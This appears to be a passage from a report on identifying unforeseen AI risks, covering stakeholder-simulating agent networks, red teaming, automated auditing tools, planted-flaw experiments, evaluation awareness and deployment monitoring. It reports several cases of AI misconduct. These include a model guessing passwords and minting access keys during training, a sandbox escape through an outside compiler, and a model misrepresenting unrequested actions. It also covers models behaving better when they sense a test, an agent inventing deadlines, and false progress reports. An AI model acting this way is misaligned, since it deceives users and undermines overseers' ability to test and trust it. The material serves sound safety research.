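Giving six agents different moods doesn't give them different jobs or different people to consider. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried to fix this in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* by having a language model look for the people an AI system affects.

The process starts with five general roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. The model takes on each role and lists who else influences the system or feels its effects. It repeats this for every new role, merging near-duplicates, until it finds no new roles or reaches a set limit. Each role becomes an agent, with a link from the role that suggested it. The researchers remove weak links, and then any link that would create a loop, so that information flows in one direction. In each round, every agent receives the risks raised in the previous round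 by the agents with links to it, and adds its own.

A small-world network has tight clusters of neighbours and a few long links between the clusters. This structure is meant to let a cluster of, say, health workers develop a concern in detail before it reaches the engineers. Zhou and colleagues rank the resulting risks by the summed network centrality of the agents that raised them. They compared three kinds of centrality. The two most relevant here are degree centrality, which counts an agent's links, and betweenness centrality, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. Ranking by betweenness therefore favours risks raised by agents that connect otherwise separate groups.

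They tested the method on a chatbot companion. The scores below are on a five-point scale, and "quality" combines plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to this use.

| Method | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents without a designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Hierarchical network | 3.73 | 2.95 |
| Random network, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
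| Small-world network, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| The same, with only the five starting roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |

The last row shows that without the search for more stakeholders, the small-world network scored about the same on novelty as a single prompt. Adding stakeholders raised novelty by 1.12 points, while using a small-world network instead of a random one added 0.26. Most of the gain seems to come from asking who else the system affects, which the benefits office could do with pen and paper. For example, an applicant would name a landlord, and the landlord would name the two clerks at the housing association.

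The scoring has a serious weakness for anyone interested in unlisted risks. The researchers matched the agents' risks to 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops, and reused five experts' ratings of those risks rather than having experts rate the agents' risks directly. Only 108 of the 244 had a match. A risk that the agents raised and no practitioner had thought of apparently received no score, so the novelty figures leave out the risks that would be new to the practitioners.

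A risk can receive a high novelty rating even if the field already knows about it. The agent playing a parent earned the top novelty score for raising the risk that users come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already documented this harm.

### Workshops and stories from affected people

Simulating parents and landlords is at best preparation for talking to real ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that their agents may be caricatures, and that companies must not present the agents' output to regulators as evidence from stakeholders.

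They also ran a study with 40 chatbot users, divided into 11 teams. Most participants were young, frequent users, and the majority came from non-Western backgrounds. Each team read a short report on the risks of a chatbot companion and then drew a Futures Wheel. Five teams read about risks from the AI practitioners' workshops, while the other six read about the same number of risks from the simulated network.

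Teams with the network's list found 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring, so the difference came from the second ring (8.7 against 5.2) and the third (7.2 against 5.2). Teams with the list found more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks, but slightly fewer privacy and security risks.

This is encouraging for a method that needs so few resources, but 11 teams is a small sample, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference. Nobody rated whether the additional risks were plausible. Every team also had a list, so the difference may be due as much to the practitioners' list narrowing people's thinking as to the network's list widening it.

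Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams with and without an AI tool that offered hints on request, grouped notes and looked up similar real incidents. They held ten workshops with 54 people, who used the Futures Wheel, empathy mapping or no structure. In empathy mapping, a team picks one person whom the system affects and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Both structured methods did clearly better than unstructured brainstorming.

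For a chatbot companion, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Outside experts rated the risks from teams with the tool as more plausible, likely and severe, but no more novel. For a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, the totals were 46 with the tool and 42 without, with no significant gain on any of those ratings. Benefits law, like kidney allocation, is specialised, so the office should probably expect results closer to the kidney case. Participants mostly turned to the tool when they ran out of ideas or time, and one said that people under time pressure became less critical of it.

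Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, the opposite of what Fröhling and colleagues found. The instructions may explain the difference. Fröhling and colleagues instructed their agents to produce systemic consequences, while Govers and colleagues' tool gave short suggestions to teams playing the part of developers. All three studies come largely from the same research group at Nokia Bell Labs, so the disagreement isn't between competing laboratories, and where the studies agree, they don't independently confirm each other.

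Scenario-writing gives participants more freedom than a wheel because they write a story about how people might use a technology and what happens as a result. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) recommends it for finding unexpected risks in a particular setting while involving non-experts and diverse communities. For the benefits office, a tenant's story about opening the third letter after a night shift might explain better than a diagram why people give up.

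The review *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) found that researchers who used scenarios involved other people in some way in 56 of 59 papers. But participation can range from owning the project to ranking options that somebody else wrote, and a tenant who only ranks the office's existing concerns is unlikely to add a new one.

Outside such research, contact with affected people is less common. The Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024) argues that many harms were foreseeable but nobody did the analysis, and that connections with the people who will use a technology "can be rare-to-nonexistent". The office would have particular trouble reaching people who have stopped applying, but a food bank or a tenants' advice service may know some of them.

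### Long lists from similar minds

A longer list of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that suggests possible harms of an AI application to the people building it. Its users listed about four more harms than people with a written guide, but the harms were no more likely or severe on average. If the extra harms are as likely and severe as the rest, some are probably worth listing. Someone still has to read the whole list, though, and a city office with 47 risks per system may not act on any of them.

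Running the agents again does not replace asking someone else. Fröhling and colleagues found that the number of unique risks levelled off after about 20 runs, and that the mix of topics was nearly identical from run to run. An assessor could easily conclude from this that the list is almost complete, when the model may just be unable to generate more. Estimates of how many risks remain are also distorted, because two lists from one model overlap more than two independent lists would.

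Switching models may not help much. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and a model from Meta, and environmental harms were almost entirely absent from the output of all three. The experts and laypeople who drew wheels missed them too. The two specialists who reviewed the toy's risks raised electronic waste after the researchers asked them what the list lacked.

### Checking predictions against events

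All these studies measure quality by asking people whether a risk sounds plausible, likely or new. Such ratings can filter out nonsense, but also real risks that people find surprising. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised other researchers, so a group that requires unanimous agreement would probably have left it off its futures wheel.

A better test would be to wait and see which of the predicted harms occur. None of the studies described here does this, and such checks seem to be rare, partly because many foresight researchers don't regard their work as prediction. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) explains that scenario-writing aims for plausibility and explicitly avoids predicting events. That aim is sensible for preparing people for several possible futures, but it gives an organisation no way to tell a good method from one that only produces convincing stories.

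Some tools help assessors anticipate harms by showing them what has already happened elsewhere. *RiskLens* presents a tool that matches past incidents to a new product, and also describes BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles. These tools are useful, but they don't test whether assessors' predictions are correct. The closest thing to such a test is still Shebl and colleagues' comparison of two hospital teams' lists with three years of incident reports, which concerned routine drug errors rather than effects on society.

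These predictions are hard to check. If a company acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the prediction looks wrong. Many of the risks the agents predicted, such as "social fragmentation", are too vague for anyone to say whether they have happened. Researchers can't easily test a language model on older technologies, because its training data probably describes what went wrong. They would have to record and date its predictions now, then check them in a few years.

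The benefits office can do this on a small scale by writing a prediction next to its fourth risk that applications will fall by at least 10% within six months of launch, although the number of eligible households will have hardly changed. If applications hold steady, the office can move the risk down its list. If they fall, it should ask the advice service whether people are giving up because of the letters or because the warehouse is hiring.

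## Testing models without a fixed list of failures

The benefits office could have done its interviews, control diagram and futures wheel before switching the agent on. Those methods find risks that people can work out by reasoning. Models also behave in ways that nobody would have predicted, such as giving hostile answers after training on insecure code, and testers find this behavior by running the model and looking at what it does.

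### Benchmarks and exploration

A benchmark measures only failures that somebody has already named. In exploration, testers put a model in many different situations and look for anything that seems wrong, including behaviour they have no name for yet.

Some tests are less exploratory than they look. GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, two of the 33 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues sorted under known unknowns, search automatically for new ways to get past a model's safeguards. But they test for only one kind of failure, in which the model produces something it should have refused. A program like this could send the benefits agent a million messages and still report only whether the agent had said something forbidden.

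Yu and colleagues credit two benchmarks with reaching unknown unknowns, and these also don't specify in advance which failure to look for. In one, language models write the tests. In the other, LLMArena, several models interact. Yu and colleagues see both as evidence that testers can discover unanticipated risks with a suitable method. Their examples of these risks include herding, in which agents copy one another, and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

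The results of exploratory testing are hard to compare. If one team finds three odd behaviours in a model and another finds five in its successor, the successor may be worse, or the second team may have been more skilled or had more time. Developers therefore usually turn a discovery into a benchmark once they can describe it.

### Open-ended red teaming

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk identification into three parts. SaferAI, which produced the framework, later scored twelve companies on whether they had committed to a search of this kind.

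1. The developer goes through the known risks in the literature. It may drop one only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it writes down why.
2. Testers look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming.
3. The developer models the risks from both sources, as step-by-step scenarios that lead from something the model can do, or tends to do, to a harm in the world.

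Campos and colleagues want both the developer's staff and outside organisations to do the red teaming, with enough expertise, time, resources and access to the model. They also want developers to commit not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings.

The testers' main job is to find risk factors that the developer's scenarios left out. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, a model's ability to take in very long inputs. Suppose a developer assumes that a model can help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, and therefore tests the model's knowledge. A tester then finds that the model becomes helpful after reading material that the user supplies. The developer had listed biological risk but missed this route to it. The developer has to revise the scenario and repeat the assessment, because a low score on the knowledge test no longer shows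 that the model is safe.

The framework calls for a systematic way to explore the system, but testers decide what to vary. For the invented benefits agent, they could vary the applicant's language, mood and honesty, the contents of the attachments, the length of the exchange and the tools the agent can use.

Surprises go through several stages of triage. Testers first check whether a finding is real. Significant findings then get increasingly thorough review and eventually their own scenario. For the early stages, Campos and colleagues suggest fishbone diagrams, which sort the possible causes of an event into branches. They don't prescribe a format for the record. A useful entry would probably give the exact input, the model version, how often the behaviour recurred on retries, and what the tester expected. The tester's expectation is easy to leave out, but without it a colleague who reads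 the entry six months later may not see what was odd.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes a surprise that changed what the company measured. Early in the model's training, staff reading its attempts at computer tasks noticed that a few tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password. The model guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys for itself, and the training process rewarded it for getting in.

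Anthropic then built an evaluation from other computer tasks that had not shown this fault in training. In that evaluation, every production Claude model guessed at credentials every time it faced a login screen, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious hacks in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic next audited all its computer-use training environments, found that around half either encouraged hacking or left an easy way to do it, and temporarily removed those from future training. The people who noticed the problem were reviewing training data and were not a red team in the usual sense, but the steps that followed are close to what Campos and colleagues describe.

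Anthropic had tested these environments adversarially before using them. It missed the hacks because the older models it tested with weren't capable enough to find them, and because it had not retested old environments after improving its checks. When exploration finds no failures, that result therefore applies only to the model tested and the date of the test. If the supplier of the benefits agent switches to a stronger model, the office should assume that its earlier results no longer apply.

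Campos and colleagues point out that most risk management work can happen before a model is finished. Developers can write scenarios and set thresholds during training, but open-ended red teaming needs a model to test. Much of the red teaming therefore happens shortly before launch, when a company is probably least willing to hear about a new problem.

### How an automated audit works

Anthropic began to use automated auditing agents because the number and complexity of possible behaviours far exceeded what its researchers could test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool for this purpose. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that an independent non-profit took over its development in May 2026. Version 3.0, which coincided with the handover, lets researchers adjust the auditing model and the model under test separately.

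An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target model's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind and try something else.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour on a list of dimensions, such as deception or flattery.
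4. People read some of the transcripts, check whether the judge was right and look for patterns.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each target model with two different auditors, and three judges scored every transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model. xAI's Grok 4 had an elevated score for deceiving users, but the score measured only the amount of deception, not the kind. By reading the transcripts, the researchers found that Grok 4 often took an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned.

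The invented benefits office hires a contractor to run a small audit on a copy of its agent that can't send real letters. One seed is an instruction for the auditor to play an applicant who keeps promising to send proof of rent and never does. In eleven of the transcripts, the agent writes that the claim will close on Friday unless the document arrives. The office has no such rule. Its software closes a claim 14 days after a second request.

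The judge's instructions are to look for rudeness, leaks of personal data and wrong decisions. It gives these transcripts good marks because the agent is polite and the simulated applicant finally sends the document. One of its summaries mentions that the agent "created some urgency". A caseworker who knows the rules reads that summary, searches the other transcripts for dates and groups the eleven together. The agent is inventing deadlines to hurry claimants, and a tenant who can't get a letter from the housing association by Friday might well give up. The office adds invented deadlines to its list as a fifth risk.

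Anthropic's own audits are much larger. For the September system card, it used about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and ran about 4,100 sessions on each model. The auditor could give the target real tools on isolated computers. It could also continue from real internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret, because they depend on which scenarios the set includes, and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

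Experts reviewed by hand only hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts generated for the whole alignment assessment, and models helped to review the rest. The auditors in this case were Mythos 5 and a variant of it, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. Closely related models may overlook the same things, so a judge from another developer would be a useful check. Petri 2.0 used three judges from three companies. The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, which is a reason for caution if Anthropic later uses it as a judge.

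### Seeds and scoring rubrics as fixed categories

An automated audit still relies on two lists that people wrote, the seeds and the dimensions that the judge scores, even though it doesn't use a fixed list of questions.

Anthropic spends most of its seed-writing time on brainstorming. The writers take ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, and include situations that may only matter for more capable models. They draft rough seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. Version 2.0 added 70 seeds this way, including some on collusion between agents and on private information that could clear another person of wrongdoing. This brainstorming has much the same limits as a futures wheel. However, a seed leaves more room for surprise than a benchmark question, because the auditor and the target can take the conversation somewhere the seed's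 writer didn't expect.

The guidance also recommends dropping seeds when it is unclear what they measure. This keeps the results tidy, but an office looking for unlisted risks should probably keep a few. For example, the seed "Play an applicant who has misunderstood what the agent is for" measures nothing in particular, but it might have revealed that people confide in the agent about their debts.

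The context an automated auditor receives can also affect what it draws out of a model, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). Two teams could therefore run the same tool on the same model and get different findings because they gave the auditor different context.

Most of the judge's scoring dimensions exist because someone has already identified a failure. Anthropic has the judge score every transcript on every dimension where a score is possible, so it checks even a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda and sexual content. Most of these checks find nothing, but they can reveal a known failure where nobody would have looked for it.

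A failure that has no scoring dimension of its own can still affect the scores on general dimensions. Anthropic's judge has a catch-all score for misaligned behaviour, and Petri's judge scores how bizarre a transcript is. These scores can pick up some unlisted failures, but only if the judge rates the behaviour as strange. A judge model is unlikely to rate an invented deadline as strange, because real organisations often send letters with deadlines, and only someone who knows the office's rules can tell that this one is false.

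The system card lists seven possible blind spots in the audit. Two of them, scenarios with several agents and tasks that are impossible to complete, match the conditions under which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A third is that most sessions are in English, which is also the gap in the benefits office's test files. The other four are unrealistic scenarios, flaws in the test computers that reveal the test, very long tasks, and subtle changes in a model's behaviour after a user's prompts have bypassed its safeguards.

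Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers, not its own evaluations, caught the recent incidents. In the latest, which was fairly mild, a partner put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its existing transcripts, where nobody had been looking for this behavior, and found that Fable 5, an earlier model, had done the same thing in the same evaluation.

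Anthropic has since added measures of sandbox escape and motivated reasoning to its audit. The audit is now better at finding the kinds of problem that surprised the company this summer, and Anthropic will presumably add more measures after the next unexpected problem.

As an experiment, Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model wrote that the draft was accurate, but that its list of blind spots omitted some gaps staff knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviour that rare, which it considers an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

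### Experiments with planted flaws

None of these audits shows what share of a model's flaws the auditors found. To help estimate that share, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask other people or models to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment of this type. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective: to get high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, even where the scorer was known to be wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the experiment tested only one flaw in one model, and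 the teams also had different members.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on enough models to calculate rates. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on example conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The combinations gave 56 models.

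The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The researchers told it that its target had a planted behaviour, and it could talk to the target as a person would. At the end of each run it gave ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
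|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus Petri transcripts from the default seeds | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus one of three unusual ways to prompt the target | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the target's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unusual prompting techniques, such as having the model continue a raw text outside any conversation, made no difference by themselves. They became useful when a helper model produced a diverse batch of prompts and returned all the answers together. The variety of prompts therefore seems to have helped more than the techniques, which is encouraging for a small office because varying prompts takes few resources.

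The Petri result shows how much the seeds matter. Sheshadri and colleagues used the default seeds from Petri's first version, which mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and were not designed to cover every worrying behaviour. With the Petri transcripts, the agent recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 without them. But it recognised a planted behaviour about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, against 60 without them. An auditor who ran the agent both with and without the transcripts might have caught most cases of both behaviours, whereas one who repeated a single approach would have kept missing much the same things.

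Tools that look inside the model helped less than one might expect from the 2025 experiment. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The 2025 teams were human researchers who also had the training data, while Haiku 4.5 had modest investigative ability even by the standards of February 2026. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

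Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can find good evidence without improving the agent's results. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times it couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or it saw the evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it. OpenAI's human testers had similar trouble with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would report a flaw in a sound model. With ten guesses per run, false alarms could be a serious problem in practice, because someone has to follow up each one. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a game that also includes honest work. One researcher carried out AI safety projects, sabotaging some and doing others honestly. Auditors examined one complete record at a time without knowing which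 kind it was, and they struggled to catch the sabotage.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the auditor knows there is a flaw to find and planting can leave traces. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession, it did little better than ordinary conversation. If two ways of planting the same behaviour can differ this much in how easily it is found, a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training could differ from both.

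On the other hand, natural flaws may be easier to find than those planted in the AuditBench models, which were trained not to confess. Many natural flaws, such as ChatGPT's flattery, are easy to see.

A more serious limitation for unlisted risks is that the researchers chose all 14 behaviours from things people already worry about. An auditor who runs through familiar concerns has a fair chance of naming the right one in ten guesses. The AuditBench figures are therefore the best available measurement of how often an auditor finds a familiar kind of flaw in an unfamiliar model, and the rate for unfamiliar flaws is probably lower.

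### Models that notice the test

Testing also relies on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state went through the audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far an awareness of being tested had influenced what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge connected this awareness to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

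In one small experiment, a model behaved better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting shortcut. After peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative.

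OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and a false one.

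The two results are easier to reconcile if models respond mainly to what they believe a test is measuring. peralice's sentence stated both that the model was in a benchmark and that the benchmark was about behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. This is a problem for open-ended testing, which often has no single purpose for a model to guess correctly. Testers could miss a failure because the model behaves better than it would in use, or record a failure that happens only because the model misunderstands the test.

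Developers can make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many of the seeds and added a classifier that sends the auditor's message back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. The researchers also expect some effect on test awareness that models don't mention, but they have no concrete evidence of its size.

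The added realism also had a drawback. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed the opportunities, which the rewritten scenarios introduced later and surrounded with ordinary work. An assessor who saw only the lower scores could easily have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

Models that notice they are being tested are part of a broader trend of AI systems becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report on pre-release tests of frontier models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's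 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight is also needed after an incident, to understand what happened. Automated audits also rely on reading a model's actions and reasoning, so they would probably become less reliable too.

Comparing tests with real use is a partial remedy, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between them. The benefits office can make this comparison for its fifth risk by searching the letters the agent sent during the pilot for dates and checking each date against the office's rules. If those letters also contain invented deadlines, the test didn't create the problem. If they don't, the contractor's simulated applicants may have been more exasperating than real ones.

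## Finding new risks after deployment

The letters from the pilot are a small sample. Once the hypothetical benefits agent handles every application in the city, it will encounter situations that no interview, diagram or test covered.

Some risks appear only after deployment, partly because a pilot is too small to reveal rare mistakes. If the agent makes a particular mistake in one letter out of 5,000, a pilot of 500 letters has only about a 10% chance of including it, but an office that sends 40,000 letters a year will make it about eight times. People also find their own uses for a system, as when applicants wrote to the agent about their debts, and they adapt once they learn how it works. An applicant who discovers that any reply stops the 14-day clock might send a blank page to gain time. The agent also interacts with other organisations' systems, which the city can't test.

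In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that a model can respond differently to the same input, so it may pass a test and later fail on the same question. Their report for NIST draws on 87 papers and three workshops NIST held in 2025. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An office that only reviews the agent's accuracy every quarter covers part of functionality and misses human factors, such as unread drafts and applicants who give up. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which could mean that researchers have neglected them.

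### Grouping conversations by topic

A company with millions of conversations can't have people read them all, and its users wouldn't want it to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to show analysts what people use its models for, without requiring the analysts to read conversations or to know what they are looking for. It works in five steps:

1. For each conversation, Clio extracts "facets", such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. A language model writes the ones that need judgment.
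2. Clio converts one facet, usually the topic, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy from broad to narrow.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map, which they can colour by, for example, how fast each cluster is growing.

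Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves out private details when it describes a conversation, and again when it summarises a cluster. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, another model call checks the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's remaining clusters. On about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a city office could afford.

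Clio does not formally guarantee privacy, however, and other researchers have since examined how its summaries might leak private information. The title of *CLIOPATRA* (2026) refers to "extracting private information" from them. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a summary containing an email address next to the topic of side effects from anxiety medication. Anyone who knows whose address it is would then learn something about that person's health. *CanaryBench* recommends several layers of redaction for any organisation that publishes such summaries.

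The minimum cluster size is a particular problem for small organisations. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example. If twelve applicants a month write to the benefits agent about violent partners, a tool with that minimum would discard the cluster the office most needs to see. The office could lower the minimum and strictly limit who sees the results. Anthropic does something similar in safety investigations. It drops both the minimum size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

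### Failures that nobody had searched for

Clio's published successes mostly involve patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but staff investigated, found a network of automated accounts, and banned it. In another case, a cluster of accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play.

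Anthropic's policies already prohibited coordinated abuse, so these are new instances of a known risk. The company also used Clio to look for unknown risks after it released a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policies also prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues therefore give good evidence that clustering finds things other checks miss, but little evidence that it finds new kinds of harm.

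*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more directed search at OpenAI. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. The judges work without a list of expected failures, and other models group their diagnoses into themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec.

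In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and reported progress while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data. It also ended eight messages in a row with much the same offer of further help, which would have been harmless in a single message. Most of the examples break a general rule in the Model Spec, such as honesty, but a tester would have had trouble listing these specific violations in advance.

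A search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss harmful conversations that users like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In separate feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI's judges would probably have missed many of these conversations.

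Sharma and colleagues chose the three types of harm beforehand, so theirs was not an open search either. But the clusters contained details that nobody had specified. In one cluster, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some people who sent messages the model had drafted later regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential to distort a person's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

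The clearest case of a new kind of failure is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They know of no other significant new type of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across those releases.

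Calculator hacking began as an oddity, but OpenAI now tracks it much like an entry in a risk register. Its researchers named the behaviour, wrote instructions for a model to recognise it, and now count it in each release alongside other known failures. In GPT-5.4 it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses.

The researchers found no new type of failure in GPT-5.4's conversations. New types may be rare in ordinary chat, or the automated audit may not be good at recognising them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one fairly common behaviour to judge the audit's sensitivity by.

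### Incident databases and near misses

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases where AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. An assessor can use them without access to anyone's conversations. For example, the benefits office might read that another city's agent kept writing to people who had died. It could add this to its register as a candidate risk, run a few test files through its own agent, and either keep the entry or record why the problem can't happen there.

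Both databases are a good source of ideas about what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because they rely mainly on news reports. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". A chatbot that insults a celebrity may have an entry within days, while several hundred late letters in one city may never get one. A rise in entries can therefore reflect journalists' interest as much as the frequency of harm. The databases also use different criteria, so their totals aren't comparable.

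Slow harms are even less likely to appear. If eligible people gradually stop applying for benefits, the incident has no date, and often nobody knows that it happened to them. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research on harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

Near misses can reveal a risk before it causes an accident. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported it through the airline's new internal reporting scheme, and United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

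The report had identified the hazard, but the warning reached only one company. In 1976, the United States started a national reporting system for all airlines. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, keeps reporters' names confidential, and publishes what it learns. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

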